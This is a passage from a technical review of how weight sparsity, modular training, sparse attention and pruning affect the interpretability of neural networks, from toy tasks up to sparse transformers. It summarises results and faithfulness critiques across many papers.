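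Even with weight decay, the algorithm was hard to identify. Nanda and colleagues wrote that their analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort" and that their measures of training progress apply only to small networks on one task. The analysis was difficult partly because an L2 penalty stays the same when a pattern rotates, so it doesn't push the network to align its circles with individual nodes.

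An L1 penalty encourages a network to represent features in individual nodes. Liu and colleagues used brain-inspired modular training on addition modulo 59, and two circles appeared directly in the values of individual nodes, without the statistical processing that earlier studies had needed. The network had three branches. Two used the circles and one used a three-dimensional bow-tie shape. Removing any one branch cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the branches to majority voting, but if each branch could find the answer alone, the remaining two would still agree on it, so the large drop suggests that the branches depend on each other.

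The layout was also unstable. Adding random noise of about one millionth to the starting weights changed many of the connections near the output, although the overall tree shape remained. An edge-by-edge description of one of these networks may therefore not apply to the network from another training run.

### Training for separate modules

These successes all involved networks small enough to examine as a whole. For larger ones, researchers would like modules that they can study one at a time, and some networks develop modules when researchers prune them. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tried to produce modules with a penalty. They divided the nodes into clusters and measured clusterability:

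C = squared weights inside clusters / all squared weights

With two clusters chosen at random, C would be about 0.5. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the best division they found gave only 0.6. They therefore rewarded a high C during training, usually with four clusters, which weakened the edges between clusters but not the edges within them.

For each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, Golechha and colleagues removed the edges that did not contribute and counted the remaining parameters. On average, circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters than those in the clustered network. Edges between clusters made up less than 0.4% of the network, so deleting them could not account for the difference, and training must have reorganised the rest.

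But the clusters did not specialise more than arbitrary groups of nodes in ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, some clusters were both necessary and sufficient for a particular class, such as trucks, but so were some groups in the ordinary network. When Gemma, a language model, was trained further on chemistry questions, neither the clustered nor the ordinary version specialised by topic, and the clustered version performed worse. The result for GPT-2, an older language model, was slightly more positive. In the clustered version, usually only one or two clusters could solve a given example alone, while in the ordinary version three or four groups often could. However, no single cluster could solve 80% of the examples.

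In an earlier workshop paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, some of the same researchers reported that the clusters learned different, separate and smaller circuits (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024). The 2025 version also reports smaller circuits but concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected".

A controlled experiment suggests why. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two modules of 25 nodes, each of which saw a picture of one digit. The network had to name one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit, odd or even. If p is the fraction of possible connections between the modules that exist, a standard measure of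 modularity is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

The modularity measure Q runs from 0, when every possible connection between the modules exists, to 0.5, when none does. Networks with Q above 0.4 count as very modular, but their modules specialised only weakly, and specialisation rose sharply only near 0.5. Béna and Goodman found this pattern in all three of their tests, which were reading digits from each module's activity, switching modules off and comparing their activity across inputs. At Q = 0.4, the fraction of connections that remain, p, is one ninth, or about 69 of the 625 possible in each direction. That is far more than are needed to send one bit, so each module can still learn a great deal about the other's digit.

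When both modules saw both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise two digits. They specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because knowing one then helped to predict the other. Béna and Goodman caution that such a simple task may hide specialisation that would appear elsewhere, and that Q may not be the best measure.

Other studies also found differences between a network's structure and its function. In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, Lange et al. found that weight penalties increased modularity only modestly, while dropout, which switches off random nodes during training, increased it greatly. The modules also differed depending on whether nodes were grouped by the inputs they respond to or by their effects on the output. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, networks with two independent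 memory tasks handled both in the same units unless a penalty discouraged the networks' two groups of nodes from sharing information.

Penalising how a network uses its nodes may work better than penalising its edges. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided a layer into four groups and let only the most active group respond to each image. One part of their penalty encourages a clear winner for each image, and the other encourages all the groups to win equally often. They measured how much information the winning group gives about an image's class, which can be at most 1.39 nats with four groups.

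| Training | Accuracy on 100 classes of photographs | Information about the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 |
| Clustered weights | 57.7% | 0.049 |
| Competition | 57.8% | 0.649 |

Related classes, such as different kinds of dog, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance. Rossigneux and Haroun also switched off one group at a time, with less clear results. With competition, accuracy fell by 11.0 points more on the classes that mostly used the missing group than on other classes. This gap was 10.6 points in the ordinary network and 21.9 points with clustered weights, although a few groups handled most of the classes in the clustered network. In the next layer, competition produced the largest gap. The researchers did not test whether people could understand what happened inside a group.

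### Tasks with a short answer

Nearly all the clear successes involved tasks whose short answer the researchers already knew, because they had generated the data from a formula or chosen a problem with familiar mathematics, such as modular addition. Since a short answer existed, a network with few edges could be accurate. Knowing that answer also helped the researchers recognise it in a network and tell when a network was larger than necessary. On formulas from physics textbooks, *KAN* reports the best result from several depths and three random starts. If the function were unknown, nobody could be sure whether a pruned network was large because of an unlucky start or because the function was complicated.

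Networks also may not learn a simple solution when one exists. Béna and Goodman designed their task so that two specialists exchanging one bit could solve it, but most of their networks did not divide the work that way.

The mushroom rules are a partial exception, because the data came from a database rather than a formula, but each mushroom came with a list of named properties. The knot problem is a harder test, since nobody had given the network a formula to recover. The small network narrowed 17 inputs to three, and a network trained on only those three reached 78.2% accuracy. This is useful to a mathematician, but it is not an algorithm for computing the signature. DeepMind's earlier work on the same problem went further, starting from the large network. Input gradients showed which properties mattered, and this helped mathematicians form a conjecture, which they refined and proved.

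## Language models trained with almost all weights at zero

Nobody can write down a formula for predicting arbitrary text, so a penalty cannot reduce a whole language model to a short formula. But predicting text includes many small tasks that follow a short rule, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make models readable one such task at a time. They trained language models in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, then searched each model for the few nodes and edges that perform the task.

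### Training under a hard limit

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts which token comes next. For every token it holds a list of numbers, or channels, that each layer can read and add to. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP layers process each token on its own. In an ordinary transformer, every MLP neuron reads from and writes to every channel. Most of the models that Gao and colleagues trained have 2,048 channels, so without a limit each neuron would have 4,096 edges.

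To enforce the limit, the training program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix after every step and sets the rest to zero. It still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so one of them can return if its next update makes it larger than a weight that was kept. Training starts with all the weights available, and the program lowers the limit steadily over the first half of the run. A neuron with too few edges can stop responding to any input, so the program also keeps at least four edges for each neuron.

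With a hard limit, the researcher sets the number of edges directly instead of adjusting λ to reach it. Gao and colleagues also tried the random gates that Louizos and colleagues attach to weights. On a small language task, the gates gave a slightly higher loss than the hard limit at every level of sparsity. A strong penalty often closed all the gates, and the model then stopped learning, so the penalty needed a floor below which it no longer applied.

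The models also rely on features other than sparse weights. Only a quarter of the activations at each node location may be nonzero. One fully dense component, a table, adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current one, so the few nonzero weights elsewhere do not have to memorise common pairs. The training data is Python code written by other OpenAI models, and part of it is deliberately simple and repetitive. Gao and colleagues hoped the simple, repetitive code would make circuits easier to see in small models, but they did not test how much it contributed.

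### Finding the circuit for a task

"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" tests models on 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of Python. In one, the model has to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

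To find the circuit for a task, they give every node a switch. A node here is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head (one of several units that make up an attention layer), or a channel at the point where a layer reads or writes it. Turning a node off freezes its value at its average over the training data. The program then trains the switches while leaving the weights alone, and minimises

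task loss + c × number of nodes left on

where c sets the price of a node. A switch has no slope for training to follow, so the program borrows the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. The result is a mask, a list of the nodes to keep. A final search adjusts the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct continuation a probability of about 86%.

Gao and colleagues did the same with a dense model that predicted Python equally well overall. At any given task loss, circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in the dense one. Freezing only the few nodes in the sparse model's circuits severely damaged performance, which showed that the circuits were also necessary.

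Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Adding channels while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improved both, because a wider model spreads the same number of edges over more nodes. Longer training improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. Choosing the model with the lowest prediction loss would therefore tend to miss the most readable one.

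### Two circuits read by hand

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The opening quotation mark shares a token with a bracket, either (" or ('. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for both tokens, so it detects a quotation mark of either type. Another is positive for the double mark and negative for the single one, so it distinguishes the two types.

An attention head in a later layer carries the quotation mark's type to the end of the string. The head compares the current token's query with a key from each earlier token, and copies values mostly from the tokens whose keys match best. The key comes from the neuron that detects quotation marks, and the value comes from the neuron that records their type. The query is practically constant, so the head picks out the opening mark and copies its type whatever the current token is. A positive value raises the score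 of a closing double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a closing single mark.

The two neurons and the attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could discover this circuit without having a task in mind first, because there are so few edges to follow.

Another circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head compares this average with a threshold. Suppose an opening bracket counts as 1 and anything else as 0. After ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But after 40 tokens the nested list averages only 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the model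 would wrongly end it with one closing bracket.

The full model, with nothing switched off, makes this mistake on long nested lists. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list cause the opposite mistake. Dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists. These results are better evidence than a small edge count, because reading the circuit led to correct predictions about inputs that were not used to find it.

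The bracket circuit is less self-contained than the first. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the description leaves out another 59 nodes with 1,217 edges. The researchers also removed some apparently redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They only partly explained a third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable. Each of the three took about a day, and they had picked these tasks because the circuits looked simple.

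### What sparse training costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Part of the gap comes from hardware. An H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers and about 60 trillion on everything else. Weights scattered among zeros do not form dense blocks, so the chip processes them at the slower rate. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but never to close it, so they do not think anyone will train a leading model this way.

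They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, in November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed both this limit and the cost of training as unsolved. In the more complex circuits, concepts remain spread over several nodes that also have other functions. A capable model may also perform some tasks in ways that have no simple description, and even a perfect method would then return an enormous circuit. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls the results promising but says there is "no guarantee that this approach will extend to more capable systems".

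One way around the inefficiency of sparse models is to use one to explain a dense model that already exists. Gao and colleagues train the sparse model alongside a series of bridges, small modules that convert each layer's activations from the dense model to the sparse one and back. The training objective rewards accurate conversion. It also rewards matching the dense model's predictions in mixed runs, where one model computes the early layers, a bridge converts the activations, and the other model computes the remaining layers.

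If the bridges work, changing a readable node in the sparse model should produce a meaningful change in the dense one. They tested this on two small dense-sparse pairs with four layers each. In the first test, the text contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They set the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type to its value for a single mark and sent the change across the bridge, and the dense model's probability of a closing single mark rose steeply. In the second test, the change was meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

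These results are preliminary. The sparse model is trained to match the dense one, and two successful edits cannot show that both models always compute their answers in the same way. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on text that matters for safety, such as cases of deception, to save computation.

### Circuits the full model does not use

A circuit is faithful if it reaches its answers in the same way as the full model. In early 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the work on models trained on simple children's stories and found that small, readable circuits can be very unfaithful.

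The researcher mostly confirmed the main result on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a full stop or a question mark. On the two pronoun tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

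The researcher then invented a nonsensical task: after a sentence opening with a man's name, the model should predict "is" instead of "he", and after a woman's name it should predict "when". Ordinary text would not teach a model this rule. Yet the mask selected a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability above 95%. This circuit was larger than the one for the real task, which needed about ten nodes, but it was still very small.

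Deleting nodes can create a behaviour because nodes often cancel each other. Suppose node A adds 2 to the score of "is" after a man's name and node B subtracts 2. In the full model, the name has no effect on that score. If the mask deletes B, every man's name raises the score of "is", and A looks like the start of a circuit for the nonsense rule. A large model has a huge number of such combinations, and training the mask amounts to searching them for one that gives the required answers.

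Circuits for the sensible tasks had related faults. In the full model, an attention head attended strongly to the name when predicting "he" or "she". The circuit lacked the nodes that control where this head attends, so the head attended equally to all tokens. The circuit still worked because the mask had kept only value nodes that respond almost only to names. Someone who read the circuit would miss that the full model uses attention to pick out the name.

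Some nodes changed meaning after pruning. One was negative for women's names in the circuit but positive for men's names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model. A label that someone gives a node in the pruned circuit may therefore be wrong for the full model they set out to understand.

The sentences with two names gave the clearest failure. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. The researcher trained masks only on sentences with one man and one woman, where the shortcut of choosing the opposite gender to the second name also gives the right pronoun. The full model was right on 89% of these sentences and on 81% of those where both names had the same gender, so it cannot have relied on the shortcut. Of 100 masks trained from different random starts, 77 reached the target loss,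 but many of these gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched, as the shortcut would.

Layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers, contributes to the problem. It rescales a token's activations to a fixed size before the model computes its output. Suppose that in the full model the whole signal has size 10 and the part favouring the right answer has size 1. Rescaling the whole signal to size 1 shrinks that part to 0.1. If a circuit retains only 0.2 of that part, but its whole signal has size 0.4, the same rescaling raises the part to 0.5. When the researcher fixed the rescaling at the values from the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same accuracy. These circuits generalised better to sentences with matching genders in a model with 3,072 channels, but worse in one with 1,024, so this correction alone does not make circuits faithful.

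All these findings concern the method of extracting circuits, and the researcher acknowledges that they are little evidence of whether sparse training itself is promising. The replication also set deleted nodes to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. The researcher later thought that using averages might have given more faithful but larger circuits, with about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name.

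Gao and colleagues argued that freezing nodes at their averages should harm a circuit much more often than it helps, and so should rarely make a model look more interpretable than it is. The nonsense task casts doubt on that argument, because deleting nodes helped a great deal there. It casts less doubt on the bracket circuit, because predictions based on that circuit held in the full model. Gao and colleagues also said that their circuits do not meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing, which replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with its value on another, randomly chosen text.

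Part of this danger was already known. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores depend heavily on seemingly minor details of how researchers delete nodes. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) warns that circuits found by zeroing or averaging may reflect how a damaged model compensates. Its method instead replaces each deleted node's value with its value on an altered input, such as one with the gender swapped. But Gao and colleagues had tried this and found that it misses anything the two inputs share. For instance, if both versions of a program use the same variable name, the circuit can leave out the nodes that copy the name.

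Another proposal is to delete random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or whichever subset does the most damage, instead of deleting all of them at once. In the example above, B would then sometimes be present and cancel A, so a mask could no longer pass by relying on B's absence. The search for the most damaging subset needs a restriction, such as using the same deletions for a whole batch of texts, because otherwise it can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise. For image models, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further and proves that a circuit stays faithful over whole ranges of inputs. It is an open question whether sparse language models still have much smaller circuits than dense ones under tests like these, so the sixteenfold figure may not hold.

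### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim study individual weights without using masks or hand-picked tasks. They set a single weight to zero and note where in a large body of text the model's predictions change most. A language model then reads those places and proposes short rules, written as Python functions, for when the weight matters. One rule might be "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

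They score each rule by restoring the weight in some places and not in others. The damage is the rise in prediction loss when the weight is zero everywhere. Recovery is the share of this damage that disappears when the weight returns only where the rule applies. The inverse is the share that disappears when the weight returns only where the rule does not apply. Then

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

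Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.008, so the inverse is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. A rule that picked up to half of the places at random would score at most 0.5 on average.

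Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested OpenAI's sparse Python model, a sparse and a dense model from the replication, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. Because a rule may fit one text by luck, they also scored the rules on new text. For the strictest measure, the robust rate, a weight's average score over ten new samples must reach the threshold and be reliably higher than an uninterpretable weight would score.

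| Model | Interpretable on the original text | On fresh text | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which share a design and differ in sparsity. The robust rate is about six times higher in the sparse model. But that model has only about 2% of its weights left, so if the two models are otherwise the same size, the dense one contains about eight times as many interpretable weights, scattered among a far larger number that nobody can explain. Sparse training helps a reader mainly by removing most of the weights that would have had no explanation.

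Single weights can also show more detail than single neurons. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and different incoming weights matter for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. In the sparse story model, a neuron responds to verbs of speech. Some of its incoming weights raise its value at words such as "said" and "whispered", while others lower it at "thought" and "believed".

Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model fail the robust test. Some of them may have a meaning that the rules cannot express, because each rule can use only a few neighbouring tokens. For one weight involved in closing strings, the best rule scored −0.98 when it could use only the current token and 0.83 when it could use the previous eight. The rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the ranking of the four models stayed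 the same.

A reader can learn from such a rule when a weight matters, but not what the weight then contributes to the computation. The test involved no people, so it is unclear how much a person would learn about a whole model from thousands of separate rules.

### Small circuits in ordinary models

Sparse training would be hard to justify if dense models already had circuits small enough to study. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model with eight billion weights. Their main test was subject-verb agreement, as in "The secretaries near the cars have", where the verb must agree with "secretaries" rather than "cars". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the correct verb almost perfectly.

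Earlier researchers had found much larger circuits, partly because they measured the output of each MLP layer, which is a mixture of its neurons' activations. Arora and colleagues measured the activations before mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better estimate of each neuron's influence, plain neurons did as well as features from sparse autoencoders. On a harder task, which required going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps and could change the answer by altering them.

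The result weakens the case for sparse training, but the dense and sparse models' circuits are not equivalent. Arora and colleagues count neurons, and each neuron in a dense model still has thousands of edges, whereas a sparse model's circuit is small enough to draw with every edge. Arora and colleagues' circuits can also differ from one input to the next, while Gao and colleagues look for a single circuit that covers a whole task. Arora and colleagues test faithfulness by freezing the other neurons at their average values, so neurons that cancel each other could make these results misleading too. The risk is probably lower than with a trained mask, because they rank neurons by estimated influence instead of searching directly for a combination that gives the right answers.

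Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, also aim for few edges, but introduce them after training by replacing a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse ones, W ≈ AB. This inserts a row of intermediate units, each of which reads from a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B. If four outputs are each the sum of the same four inputs, direct connections take 16 edges, while one intermediate unit takes eight. They choose A and B so that AB behaves like W on typical activations, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries.

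To check whether sparse edges were responsible for any gain, the researchers also factorised a matrix exactly into dense factors. The resulting circuits needed more edges than the sparse ones to reproduce the same behaviour. Sparse factorisation worked on single matrices in models of up to 27 billion weights, and in most comparisons it gave circuits with fewer edges than other ways of rewriting a dense model.

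They then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small with factorised versions and compared the result with a model trained from scratch with equally many nonzero weights. After fine-tuning, the factorised model had a prediction loss of 3.44, against 3.45 for the sparse-trained model, and used 20.6 million tokens of text instead of 2.9 billion. The two models' circuits were about equally good on two of four tasks. On the other two, deleting the sparse-trained model's circuit barely hurt its performance or improved it, whereas deleting the factorised model's circuit did hurt performance.

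This comparison favours the new method. The token count excludes GPT-2's original training, although the factorisation starts from the trained model. The sparse-trained model was also only about 68% sparse and had no limit on its activations, whereas OpenAI's sparsest models have about 99.9% of their weights at zero. A fair comparison would need models as sparse as those. Yan and colleagues also examined six prominent units in a circuit for comparing numbers, and four of them seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. However, they warn that the units interact and should not be assumed to have a single meaning each.

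### Sparse attention and sparse activity

Weights are the same for every text, but an attention head also forms temporary links between tokens, which change with the text. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, make these links sparse in models that someone else has already trained. They give each possible link a random gate, whose chance of opening depends on the two tokens, and train the model to

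minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to prediction loss ≤ τ

where τ is a target close to the original model's loss. So instead of choosing λ, the researcher decides how much accuracy to give up, and the training program adjusts the strength of the penalty to match. In GPT-2, the loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50 with only 0.22% of the links active. In OLMo, a model with seven billion weights, it rose from 2.24 to 2.29 with 0.44% active.

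Circuits in the sparse versions needed 5.4 to 97 times fewer links than those in the original models to reproduce 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. Some reduction was inevitable because the sparse versions had lost over 99% of their links. The number of attention heads is more informative because the penalty isn't based on it, and the circuits needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads. For example, the sparse GPT-2 needed nine heads to copy a sequence of letters, compared with 61 in the original.

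Draye and colleagues tried replacing the deleted parts with zeros and with their averages, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuits. Given the nonsense task, that is a questionable way to choose, though they treated sparse and dense models alike. Their method makes it easier to see which tokens influence each other, but it leaves the weight matrices dense and does not simplify what the heads and neurons compute from those tokens.

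In the newest of these studies, *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. They limited how many neurons could be active at once, but allowed all the weights to be nonzero. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, and for each token only the eight with the largest activations keep their values.

To test the neurons, a language model described each one from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to guess which new passages would activate it. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, 60.5% for a dense model with the same prediction loss, and 66.7% for a dense model with the same number of neurons. Most of the gain therefore came from limiting activity rather than from having more neurons.

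The circuits are small as well. Eleven neurons gave 95% of the full model's probability for "eat" after a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something. Among 15 further prompts, 14 needed at most 50 neurons to reach 95%, and the median was 12. However, each circuit covers a single prompt, and Korznikov and colleagues found it by setting the other neurons to zero. They also tested the intact model. When they forced a neuron for hunger far below its normal value, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

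This kind of sparsity may also reduce a model's ability less. Across the 35 models Korznikov and colleagues trained, making the layers 2.3 times wider roughly offset the increase in prediction loss from cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8. They take this as a sign that larger models could be sparse and readable without predicting any worse. So far, the estimate comes only from five-layer models trained solely on children's stories.

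## Pruning a network after training

Pruning takes much less computation than training a sparse model from scratch, because it starts from a trained network and sets most of its weights to zero. Engineers already prune networks to save memory and computation, so if pruned networks were also easier to understand, that benefit would require no extra work.

### Which weights to remove

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. In the small network, h₂ has a weight of 0.6 on x₁ and −0.8 on x₂, so magnitude pruning would remove the 0.6 first. That can be a mistake, because a small weight on a large input may matter more than a large weight on a small input. Suppose x₁ is usually around 10 and x₂ around 1. The weight of 0.6 then adds about 6 to h₂'s total, while the weight of −0.8 subtracts only about 0.8.

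*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a method called Wanda that allows for this. It gives each weight the score

|weight| × size of the input it multiplies

where the size comes from running the network on a sample of data. Among the weights that enter each node, Wanda removes those with the lowest scores. Here the scores are 6 and 0.8, so it would remove −0.8. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that Wanda keeps the weights that are both large and frequently used, and notes that magnitude pruning performs poorly on large models.

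At 70% sparsity, 70% of the weights are zero. Removing that many usually lowers accuracy, so engineers often finetune the network by training the remaining weights further. This makes it hard to tell what pruning did, because extra training changes a network even without pruning. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) finetuned an unpruned image classifier for two more passes through its training photographs. Its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 81.6%, and its average confidence rose from 78% to 89%. To separate the effects of pruning from those of finetuning, researchers need to compare the pruned network with a control, an unpruned copy that has had the same finetuning.

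### Counting interpretable units

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) asked whether pruning makes a network easier to interpret by removing clutter, forces several concepts into the same units, or makes no difference. They pruned ResNet-50 by magnitude, removing 20% of the remaining weights in each round. After each round, they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retrained them.

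They judged units by network dissection, which uses images with every pixel labelled for concepts such as colours, textures, objects and scenes. The method finds the areas where a unit is most active and compares them with the areas that carry each label. If the overlap is more than 5% of the area that the two cover together, the unit counts as a detector for that concept.

Out of 2,048 units, the number that were interpretable stayed steady until pruning had removed about 83% of the weights, and it barely fell until more than 90% were gone. It began to decline at about the same point as accuracy did, and detectors for objects and scenes were the most likely to disappear. Frankle and Bau concluded that the weights a network can lose without becoming less accurate are also unnecessary for its interpretability, but that pruning "does not cause interpretability to improve either".

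Although the total stayed steady, many individual units changed. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept. Only a little over half therefore kept their original concept, so labels for the dense network would often be wrong for the pruned one. Some of these changes may come from retraining rather than pruning, since the weights were reset to an early point in training each time.

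Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, pruned GoogLeNet, another image classifier, in three ways. They measured interpretability with a score that estimates how well a person could predict which new images will activate a unit, after seeing examples that do and do not activate it. Software that compares the images takes the place of the person. The score had almost no correlation with the share of weights removed (0.092).

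Some pruned networks were only 0.1% accurate, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, yet their single units still scored highly. Von Rad and Seuffert give the example of a network that mainly distinguishes colours. Its units would be easy to predict, but it would classify objects almost at random. A high score for single units therefore does not mean that anyone can understand how the network reaches correct answers, or that it reaches any. Von Rad and Seuffert also trained an unpruned GoogLeNet for 50 extra passes, but used this control only to compare accuracy.

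### Whether pruned weights form groups

Pruning might also help by splitting a network into parts that people could study one at a time. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated each network as a graph in which the strength of an edge is the absolute value of its weight. They used an algorithm to divide the nodes into groups and measured the division by its normalised cut:

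cut = sum over groups of (edge strength leaving the group / edge strength at the group's nodes)

The denominator adds up the strengths of the edges at each node in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice. Suppose two groups each have internal edges of total strength 9, and the edges between the groups have total strength 2. The fraction for each group is 2/(18 + 2), or 0.1, so the cut is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A lower cut means the groups are more cleanly separated.

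A sparse graph is easier to divide than a dense one, even if its edges are in random places. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer, zeros included, and checked whether the real network had a lower cut than its shuffled copies. The first version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), tested ten fully connected networks at 90% sparsity on each of three datasets. The real network had a lower cut than all 320 of its shuffled copies for seven of the ten networks on handwritten digits, all ten on pictures of clothing, and one of the ten on the photographs of CIFAR-10. Five of the CIFAR-10 networks were less modular than all their copies.

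The differences were also small. On clothing, the average cut was 1.88 for the real networks and 1.99 for the shuffled ones, and the 2020 version calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic". The modularity did seem to come from learning, because ten networks that had memorised random labels were all more modular than their shuffled copies, while networks that had failed to learn anything from random images were not.

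In 2021, Filan and colleagues found that pruning small convolutional networks did not make them more modular than their shuffled copies. They also tested L1 and L2 penalties on fully connected networks. Both made the graph easier to divide before pruning but not after, and both made the networks less modular relative to shuffled copies. So the usual edge penalties did not reliably produce modules in the weights, and the work on training for separate modules showed that groups visible in the weights may not do separate jobs anyway.

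### Five levels of comparison

Zhang tested whether DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, makes simpler decisions when its weights are modular. Zhang compared dense and pruned versions at five levels: weights, neurons, sparse-autoencoder features, circuits and attribution maps (a kind of saliency map). The table shows the dense network, the finetuned control, and two networks that Zhang pruned with Wanda and then finetuned.

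| Measure | Dense | Dense, finetuned | 70% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Weights: modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Neurons: how well they separate classes | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Autoencoder features: how well they separate classes | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | – |
| Circuits: share of all nodes | 15.0% | 0.24 points above dense | 15.8% | 15.8% |
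| Attribution maps: gain over random pixels | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The modularity gap is the average cut of shuffled copies minus the cut of the real network, so a larger gap means more modular weights. The gap doubled at 70% sparsity and nearly quadrupled at 90%. Most of the increase came from which weights were removed. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights among the surviving positions, the gap at 70% sparsity was 0.33 instead of 0.54.

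Finetuning lowered the network's neuron score, and pruning recovered a little of the loss. The score runs from 0.5, which is chance, to 1, which means that a neuron separates one class perfectly from the rest. The dense network scored 0.853 and the network at 70% sparsity scored 0.791, but the control, which was finetuned without pruning, scored even lower. Without that control, pruning would seem to have reduced the number of class-specific neurons. In DeiT-B, a related network, finetuning also lowered the score, and pruning lowered it further.

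Finetuning had at least as large an effect as pruning to 70% in 10 of 14 comparisons across the neuron, feature and attribution measures. Gentler finetuning, which lowered accuracy by less than one point, still changed four of six measures at least as much as pruning did. The feature scores are also hard to interpret because the autoencoders fitted the pruned networks less well.

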